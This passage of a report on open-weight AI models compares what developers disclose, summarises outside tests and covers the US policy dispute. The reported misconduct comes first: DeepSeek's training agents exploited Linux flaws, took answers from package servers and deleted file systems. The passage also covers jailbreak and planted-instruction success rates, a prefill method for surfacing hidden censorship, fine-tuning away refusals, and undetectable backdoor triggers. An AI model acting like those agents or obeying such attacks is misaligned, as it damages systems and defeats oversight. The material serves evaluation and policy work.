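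OpenAI therefore disclosed more about the computing for gpt-oss than DeepSeek does in its account of pretraining V4.1-Flash, but OpenAI withholds the same figures for its flagship models. It evidently considers these details safe to publish for a model that doesn't threaten its main business.

More American releases followed in 2026. The startup Reflection released Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, a survey in the newsletter Interconnects, calls it the strongest open American model with a permissive licence (Brand and Lambert, 2026). Nvidia published Nemotron 3.5 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, with most of its training data, which makes it more open than any of the Chinese flagships in the table.

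Chinese developers also differ in how much they release. Brand and Lambert note that Xiaomi released some of the simulated task environments it used to train its MiMo model, which is rare for a model of that size. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published important parts of their software. Moonshot released a communication library, a fast version of its attention method and a system for running agents in isolation. Moonshot's tools help other engineers, but nobody can use them to repeat Kimi K3's training without the data.

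### Tests of downloaded models

Evaluators can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission and publish whatever they find. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that it ran on its own servers. CAISI compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks.

| Test | DeepSeek | US models |
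|---|---|---|
| Obeyed overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Agents followed malicious instructions planted in their task | 12 times as often (R1-0528) | Baseline |
| Repeated misleading Chinese government narratives | 4 times as often | Baseline |

The difference in jailbreak results is large, and anyone can repeat the test on the same weights. The result shows what a company would face if it installed the DeepSeek model without adding protections. Some of the American models ran behind filters on their providers' servers, which a downloaded model lacks, so the result doesn't show that the American models themselves were that much safer. CAISI also has a government mandate to look for Chinese propaganda, so its choice of tests reflects American concerns. The models tested are now more than a year old, and the figures are weak evidence about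 V4.1-Flash.

Rager and colleagues examined censorship in more depth in a 2025 paper. They wrote the first words of a model's reasoning and let the model continue with a list of forbidden topics. They first tried this on Tulu 3, a model whose safety training data is public, and recovered 31 of 36 known topics with 1,000 prompts. They then applied it to a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and found censorship patterns that matched the Chinese government's positions.

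They also tested a version that the US company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. It answered freely at full precision, but some of the refusals returned when they stored its weights at lower precision. Nobody could have discovered this without the weights. They also applied the method to a Claude Haiku model by using prefill, which Anthropic has removed from newer versions.

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that adding political details unrelated to the code changed how R1 handled programming tasks. R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19% of cases without such details, and in 27.2% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. It refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning trace.

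CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers cannot explain the result. CrowdStrike suggested that the flaws might be a side effect of political training, and did not claim that DeepSeek had planned them. It tested many combinations of words, and some differences would appear by chance, so the Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than the refusals. Because the weights don't change, other researchers can rerun the same prompts to check whether the differences hold up.

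Downloaded copies also keep working whatever the provider decides, so researchers who had V4 Pro's weights could still use it even if DeepSeek moved its own customers to V4.1 Flash. But few researchers have the hardware to make full use of the largest models. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Safety documentation

DeepSeek publishes far less about safety than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its V4 model card covers the architecture, licence, uses and data in a few pages and contains no safety tests. The V4.1-Flash report has no section on safety testing either. It includes scores for finding and exploiting software flaws, but DeepSeek presents them as achievements and encourages people to use the abilities responsibly.

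Those scores have risen quickly. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of security research, V4.1-Flash scored 62.8%, about twice V4-Flash's 30.9% and not far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 74.3%. It was further behind on ExploitGym, which tests the ability to exploit flaws, scoring 15.3% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.7%. OpenAI can block requests for help with such tasks and suspend accounts, but DeepSeek can't do either when people run the weights themselves. Those people can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

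DeepSeek does disclose some misbehaviour it saw during training. Its agents exploited recently published flaws in Linux, took answers from servers meant to supply software packages, and sometimes deleted the entire file system. These are useful warnings for other developers, but DeepSeek doesn't say how often the incidents happened.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, as a precaution before release, Moonshot reduced the amount of hacking material in the model's training data. This suits an open-weight model better than training it to refuse, because missing knowledge is harder to restore than refusals are to remove. Outsiders can't inspect the data, but they can test whether the model is worse at hacking than its general programming skill would suggest.

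OpenAI, by contrast, fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before publishing the weights. It concluded that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. That test addresses what a malicious user could do with the weights, which ordinary safety tests on a chat model do not cover.

The law partly explains the difference. By the rule above, V4-Pro's pretraining used about a tenth of the computing needed for California's SB 53 to apply, so SB 53 probably doesn't cover the model unless post-training used many times more computing than pretraining.

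### Why companies release or withhold weights

Moonshot says it released Kimi K3 to spread advanced AI faster and to support research. It probably also had commercial motives. A company that American customers might not trust with their data can still win users by letting them run the model themselves, and outside improvements to the software make its models more attractive.

A company that publishes a model's weights can still sell access to the model. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that this was not a discount price. Most customers lack the hardware to run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, so they still pay someone else to run it.

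In October, DeepSeek also released the software it uses to run its models. Brand and Lambert cite estimates that DeepSeek had kept up to 90% of its API revenue as gross profit with this software. If the estimates are right, the release gave competing hosts a way to undercut DeepSeek, which presumably values wide adoption more than that margin.

Alibaba, by contrast, has kept Qwen4-Max closed, which brings customers to its large cloud business. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) reports that smaller Qwen4 models will follow, and Alibaba plans to publish their weights. OpenAI has followed much the same strategy with gpt-oss. As Chinese models improve, their developers have more to lose by giving away the best ones, so other companies may also keep theirs closed.

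### The dispute over American use

Many American companies have adopted Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on this, which the news site The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise.

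The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models.

How serious this objection is depends on the risk. Companies that use DeepSeek's own API risk sending confidential data to a server in China, but they can avoid this by running the weights on their own machines. The downloaded model still has political bias and weak resistance to jailbreaks, both of which CAISI and CrowdStrike have measured. A company can test for these problems and add its own filters.

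Hidden sabotage, such as training a model to write faulty code only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, is harder to rule out because no one has a reliable way to find such a trigger in the weights. There is no public evidence that a Chinese company has done this. A closed American model could also be sabotaged this way, and its customers are even less able to check, though US courts and regulators have jurisdiction over its developer.

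The chairs' most practical concern is dependence on Chinese models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, as Alibaba has for its largest model, American users would be left with ageing versions. But they could keep running and improving those versions, whereas an American provider can withdraw a closed model with a few months' notice.

Brand and Lambert report that an October order from the US Department of Homeland Security already restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. It is unclear whether the order covers models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on their outputs. Nvidia, for example, has relied heavily on DeepSeek models to train Nemotron, one of the American alternatives that a ban is supposed to encourage.

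China may also restrict releases. In October, its Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. According to Brand and Lambert, the draft would change little at first because it provides automatic approval for open-source technology, but the government could later use the approval procedure to stop a release.
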